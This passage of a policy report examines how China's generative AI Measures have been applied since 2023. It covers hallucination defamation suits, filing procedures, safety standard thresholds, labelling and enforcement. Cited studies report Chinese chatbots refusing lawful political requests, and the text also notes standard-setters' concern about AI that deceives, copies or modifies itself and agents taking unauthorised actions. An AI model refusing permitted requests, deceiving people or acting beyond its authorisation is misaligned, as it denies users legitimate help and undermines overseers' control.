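None of this would compensate Chen. Zou and Zhang criticise the Measures for focusing on duties that regulators enforce and neglecting private claims. Chen would have to sue under the Civil Code and prove fault to get damages. Cheng would treat a provider's breach of its duties under the Measures as negligence, so an ignored complaint could help her in court. Cheng would also require that someone other than Chen had seen the reply, as the stranger did. If the stranger then posted it online, he could be liable too. A Beijing court has ruled that people must verify AI-generated content before they publish it, according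 to MLex's *Beijing court rejects AI defense in defamation case*.

A Nanjing lawyer, Li Xiaoliang, brought a very similar case against the search company Baidu. Legal Daily's *舆论关注“人工智能大模型名誉侵权第一案”* (2026) reports that in 2024 Baidu's AI answers falsely said he had been sentenced to three years in prison, beside a photograph of him in his lawyer's robe. He sent a formal letter and complained repeatedly, but the claim never fully disappeared. Baidu argued in court that hallucinations were unpredictable and that it was a neutral technology provider. The courts found Baidu at fault and liable, but refused Li compensation because the technology was at an early stage and the company had taken remedial steps. MLex's *Nanjing appeal court holds China AI provider liable for hallucinated defamation* (2026) notes that the appeal ruling did not impose strict liability.

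The legal scholar Xu Wei (2025), in *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿*, had argued that damages in such cases should be low because a chatbot's reply usually reaches few people, and suggested that providers send corrections to the users who saw the false reply. Baidu apologized to Li in writing, and by September 2026 its AI seemed to be blocking his name, according to NetEase's *“AI智能回答”误称律师“获刑三年”被认定侵权* (2026). Blocking a name stops a false claim quickly, but it can keep potential clients from finding true information about a lawyer.

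## How the rules have been applied since August 2023

### Service filing and registration

Before a company opens its own chatbot to the public in China, it normally has to complete service filing (备案), which the CAC does not mention in the answers. Service filing grew out of Article 17, which requires a security assessment and algorithm filing for public-opinion services. Algorithm filing already existed for recommendation algorithms, and companies could do it up to ten working days after launch. For generative AI, regulators added service filing as a second, much harder procedure that comes before launch.

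*SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, written by the pseudonymous contributor Bit Wise for the newsletter ChinaTalk, reconstructs how this works from official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. A company usually starts with algorithm filing, which is largely a formality. If its product is open to the public, it then submits a security self-assessment, its user agreement, its annotation rules, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also creates test accounts so officials can question the model themselves. If they dislike the replies, the company fine-tunes the model and tries again, sometimes for several rounds.

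The lawyers gave conflicting accounts of who tests the models. Some said the CAC's provincial offices do, others that these offices only forward the papers to Beijing, and a few that the CAC pays outside agencies to do it. One lawyer said, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later." Both procedures remain in place. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, describe a "dual filing" requirement, with algorithm filing at the central CAC and service filing at its provincial offices.

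A company that only calls someone else's filed model, through an API or in a similar way, registers its application with the local CAC office, which is less work than filing. AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide from a firm that sells help with these procedures, bases the distinction on who controls the model. So a small firm whose homework app sends pupils' questions to a filed model can probably just register. If it downloads an open-source model and runs it on its own servers, it has to file.

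According to press reports in early September 2023, 11 companies had approved services. Later totals come from Bit Wise, MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025), the think tank CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, and the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

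| Date | Filed services | Registered applications | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 190 | No figure | Bit Wise |
| 30 June 2025 | 439 | 233 | MLex |
| November 2025 | 611 | 306 | CEIAS |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 | Cyberspace Administration of China |

In roughly the last year of that period, the number of filed services doubled and the number of registered applications tripled. Beijing alone had 325 filed services by 28 October 2026 (Qianlong, *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务*, 2026), about a quarter of the national total. The CAC publishes only successes, so outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate. One of Bit Wise's lawyers doubted that a company could formally fail, since it can always adjust its model and resubmit, but some companies may keep doing so for a long time.

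### Is it a licence?

Two leading scholars of Chinese AI policy disagree about how close registration is to licensing. Zhang writes that many companies only have to register their security assessments with local CAC offices instead of obtaining a licence. Sheehan writes that regulators turned registration into something like licensing by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them.

For companies with their own models, the evidence favours Sheehan's view, because officials test the model before launch and can keep it offline, as a licensing authority would. Zhang's description fits companies that only call a filed model. The word "filing" still has some legal importance, because China's Administrative Licensing Law does not let a ministry create a new licence through a departmental rule. However, the details of the testing date from mid-2024, and Bit Wise's sources said procedures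 changed every few months. There were 133 new filings in September and October 2026 alone, so officials may now spend less time on each model.

The CAC promised graded supervision in 2023, and the two tracks are the closest it has come. But they sort companies by who controls the model, which is a poor guide to how much harm a service could do. A start-up offering emotional counselling through a filed model might only have to register, while one that fine-tunes its own model to write wedding speeches has to file. Officials have already tested the filed model, which partly justifies the lighter requirement, but they haven't tested it for counselling.

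One lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling with the number of filings and was considering requiring the full procedure only for high-risk models. In August 2024 the CAC's head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to simplify filing and improve standards for classification and grading. Two years later, Beijing's new policy on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user, still proposed only "exploring" graded supervision, according to Science and Technology Daily's *十条举措让智能体更“能干”* (2026).

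The exemption for services not offered to the public has also been less clear in practice than in the second answer. Industry insiders told Bit Wise that regulators interpreted "public-facing" broadly and had included some products meant only for businesses.

### From "effective measures" to test questions

The Measures require providers to take "effective measures" but do not explain how a company can show that it has done so. China's technical committee for cybersecurity standards addressed this in February 2024 with a technical document, published in English by CSET as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The document expressly supports the Measures, and companies were to assess themselves against it and submit the results when filing. A national standard followed in April 2025 and took effect on 1 November 2025. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei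 Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft it.

The standard, translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), turns the broad duties into numbers.

| Subject | What the company does | Minimum or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Data sources | Samples each source before and after collecting from it | Rejects the source if over 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy" |
| Filtered training data | Has people check at least 4,000 items of each type, and software at least 10% of the data | 96% must pass the human check and 98% the automated one |
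| Blocked keywords | Keeps a list and updates it weekly | 10,000 keywords |
| Output | Tests the model with questions that it updates monthly | 2,000 questions; 90% of sampled output must pass |
| Refusals | Keeps one set of questions the model should refuse and another it should answer | 500 questions in each set |

Output passes if it contains none of 31 listed risks. The first eight closely follow the content bans in Article 4, from subversion to "false and harmful information". Nine concern discrimination, and another twelve cover matters such as trade secrets, defamation and privacy. The last two, inaccuracy and unhelpfulness, count only in sensitive fields such as medicine, finance and psychological counselling, so an ordinary chatbot doesn't fail for getting the date of a battle wrong. On accuracy in general, the standard calls only for "technical measures" to reduce errors, much as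 the Measures do.

The questions that a model should answer guard against excessive caution. They must cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs, among other subjects, so to pass, a company's chatbot has to give acceptable answers on sensitive subjects rather than refuse them all.

The standard is formally voluntary, and CSET doubts how enforceable its stricter parts are in such a competitive industry. But the standard's introduction says it supports filing and registration, which gives companies a strong reason to follow it.

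The 2024 document also covered risks that the CAC had not listed in its first answer. It told providers to watch for AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and for the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. The main text of the 2025 standard omits this passage. Companies probably lost little practical guidance, because the passage included no test or threshold, but it was the clearest sign in these documents that China's standard-setters were thinking about loss of control.

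### Labels

Article 12 left labelling to the deep synthesis rules. In March 2025, the CAC and three other bodies issued separate labelling rules, which took effect on 1 September. They require a visible or audible label showing that AI made the content, and a hidden label in the file's metadata with details such as which company's service produced it.

The rules also impose duties on companies that don't make AI content. A social media platform has to check uploaded files for the hidden label and warn its users if it finds one. If the label is missing but the platform detects signs of AI, it marks the content as suspected AI output. A user can ask a provider for a file without the visible label, but the provider must first explain the user's own labelling duties and then keep a record for at least six months.

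### Penalties and court rulings

In *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023), the accounting firm PwC expected regulators to start by guiding companies to correct their mistakes, because the CAC had removed the fines proposed in its draft. Service filing works in a similar way, since officials can demand changes before a model is released to the public.

After a service launches, regulators often enforce the rules through campaigns. In a 2026 campaign against abuses of AI applications, Beijing's regulators acted against 2,337 accounts and 57 apps and removed 92,800 pieces of content, according to Science and Technology Daily. The newspaper does not break these figures down by rule, so it is unclear how many operators broke the Measures and how many broke the labelling rules or older laws on online content.

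Courts have used the Measures to judge how careful a company should have been. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court heard a different Ultraman case, about a website that generated look-alike pictures. The site called another company's model through an API, but the court still treated it as a provider. It found that the site had infringed copyright and been careless, because it had no complaints channel, did not warn users about infringing others' rights and did not label its pictures. The site had to pay 10,000 yuan. The later rulings on hallucinations in Hangzhou and Nanjing also depended on whether the company was at fault. No company in these cases had to pay simply because it counts as a producer under Article 9.

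### How Chinese models answer

The Measures' content rules seem to have had the most visible effect, although researchers have not been able to prove that the Measures are the cause. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 political questions to models from China and elsewhere. The Chinese models refused more often and gave shorter, less accurate replies. CEIAS reports refusal rates of 30 to 60% for the Chinese models and 0 to 3% for Western ones. The gap narrowed on less sensitive questions, so weaker technology cannot fully explain it.

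A higher refusal rate could still mean only that Chinese models are more cautious in general. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested this with 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. The requests came in sets of three, with one about China, one about a foreign democracy and one about an invented place. Within each set, only the city names and the word for the government differed. A generally cautious model should treat all three alike, but the Chinese models refused the request about China substantially more often.

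They were also more likely to refuse help with organising people than help with expressing an opinion, even when the aim was to support the government. This resembles the legal test of "social mobilisation capacity", though Liu and colleagues took the idea from research on censorship of Chinese social media.

Their broader comparison of Chinese and American models gave much weaker evidence. The gap in refusal rates was 18.4 percentage points larger for political requests than for other harmful ones, but a difference that large could easily be due to chance (p = 0.243), and it disappeared when they left out two of the four American models.

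Liu and colleagues found that the Chinese models also refused some mild criticism of the government, although they could distinguish it from mobilisation when asked to classify it. This is hard to reconcile with the national standard, under which providers should answer anything that is not obviously extreme or an attempt to obtain illegal content. Companies may find refusal safer, since one banned answer could harm them far more than many needless refusals.

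Some of the control happens outside the model. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when DeepSeek-R1 was tested on 646 sensitive topics in early 2025, some requests returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk". But *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the restrictions also reappear in models distilled from R1, meaning trained on its output, so part of the control is probably in the model itself. People who download a Chinese model abroad may therefore get some of its political limits, even though the Measures apply only to services for the public in mainland China.

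Neither Pan and Xu nor Liu and colleagues claim to show that regulation caused these patterns. Training data is another possible cause. According to *State media control influences large language models* (2026), commercial models give more positive answers about China's institutions and leaders when asked in Chinese than when asked in English. The study links this to state-controlled media in the training data. A Chinese model might therefore lean towards official views even if the CAC had never issued the Measures.

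### Newer laws around the Measures

China's legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, effective 1 January 2026. The law now has an article on AI that supports research, training data and computing power and calls for closer monitoring of risks. The article places no specific duties on chatbot companies. The amendment's higher fines matter more to them, because under Article 21 of the Measures regulators first apply the penalties in existing statutes.

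Another change may come from the State Council's regulation on internet information services, which ranks above the Measures. The CAC published a second draft revision in July 2026 and said it had reworked the text to fit the amended Cybersecurity Law (Cyberspace Administration of China, *关于《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见的通知*, 2026). The draft would ban providers and users from spreading "false or misleading" information that disrupts economic and social order. This is close to the catch-all ban that the CAC dropped from the Measures in July 2023, though the older version would also have covered content that might cause such disruption.

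The CAC and four other bodies also issued final rules on human-like AI, such as companion chatbots, on 10 April 2026, and these took effect on 15 July. The law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), shows that the final text applies only to "continuous" emotional interaction, a limit absent from the December 2025 draft. Article 1 no longer lists the Science and Technology Progress Law, which the CAC had cited in that draft and in the 2023 Measures.

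A companion chatbot that uses generative AI has to follow both the Measures and the new companion rules. In the CAC's figures for September and October 2026, one of the 133 newly filed services was a human-like interactive service, so the CAC is also using the Measures' filing system for companions. The new rules also reflect a broader concern about overreliance. In July 2023 the CAC limited the duty to prevent overreliance to users who are minors, but Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) lists emotional dependence among users in general as one of the risks behind the companion rules.

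ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs* translates a critique of the draft companion rules by Chen He, a data compliance manager at a Chinese securities firm. Chen He thought the duties were very heavy and expected AI companies to object. Under the national standard, a company may train on what users type unless they switch this off, and the switch can be up to four clicks away. The draft would have required each user's separate consent for this. Chen He expected the draft to change a lot before it was final, because the Measures had.

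China still has no general AI law, which Jia and Long gave in January 2026 as the reason the CAC had to base its companion rules on other statutes. The State Council's legislative plan for 2026 calls for faster work on AI legislation, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, but that provides neither a date nor a text. A statute could replace much of the Measures. The CAC does not appear to have announced a revision, and in November 2026 it still cited the Measures under their original title, including the word "interim".

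### The 2026 answers on AI agents

On 8 May 2026 the CAC published another set of answers to reporters, about guidelines on AI agents that it had issued with the National Development and Reform Commission and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. As translated by the China newsletter Sinocism, the guidelines define agents as systems that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and act autonomously. They are a policy document, whereas the Measures are binding rules.

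The CAC repeats much of its 2023 reasoning in *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), translated by Sinocism. It again cites Xi, this time his April 2025 speech to the Politburo study session, and again wants to balance development and security. But the government had moved from making room for a new industry to setting targets for its use. In 2023, the CAC presented the rules as a way to carry out four statutes. In 2026, it presents the guidelines as a way to carry out the State Council's "AI+" policy of August 2025, which aims for more than 70% adoption of agents and similar applications by 2027.

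The list of risks changed more. Privacy is the only one that clearly carries over from 2023. In its account of the background, the CAC no longer mentions false information or bias, and it adds unauthorised actions and "behavioral loss-of-control". A company can filter or delete bad text from a chatbot, but an agent with access to someone's phone and accounts could send a message or spend money before anyone notices. Keyword lists and test questions about political content do little to prevent that.
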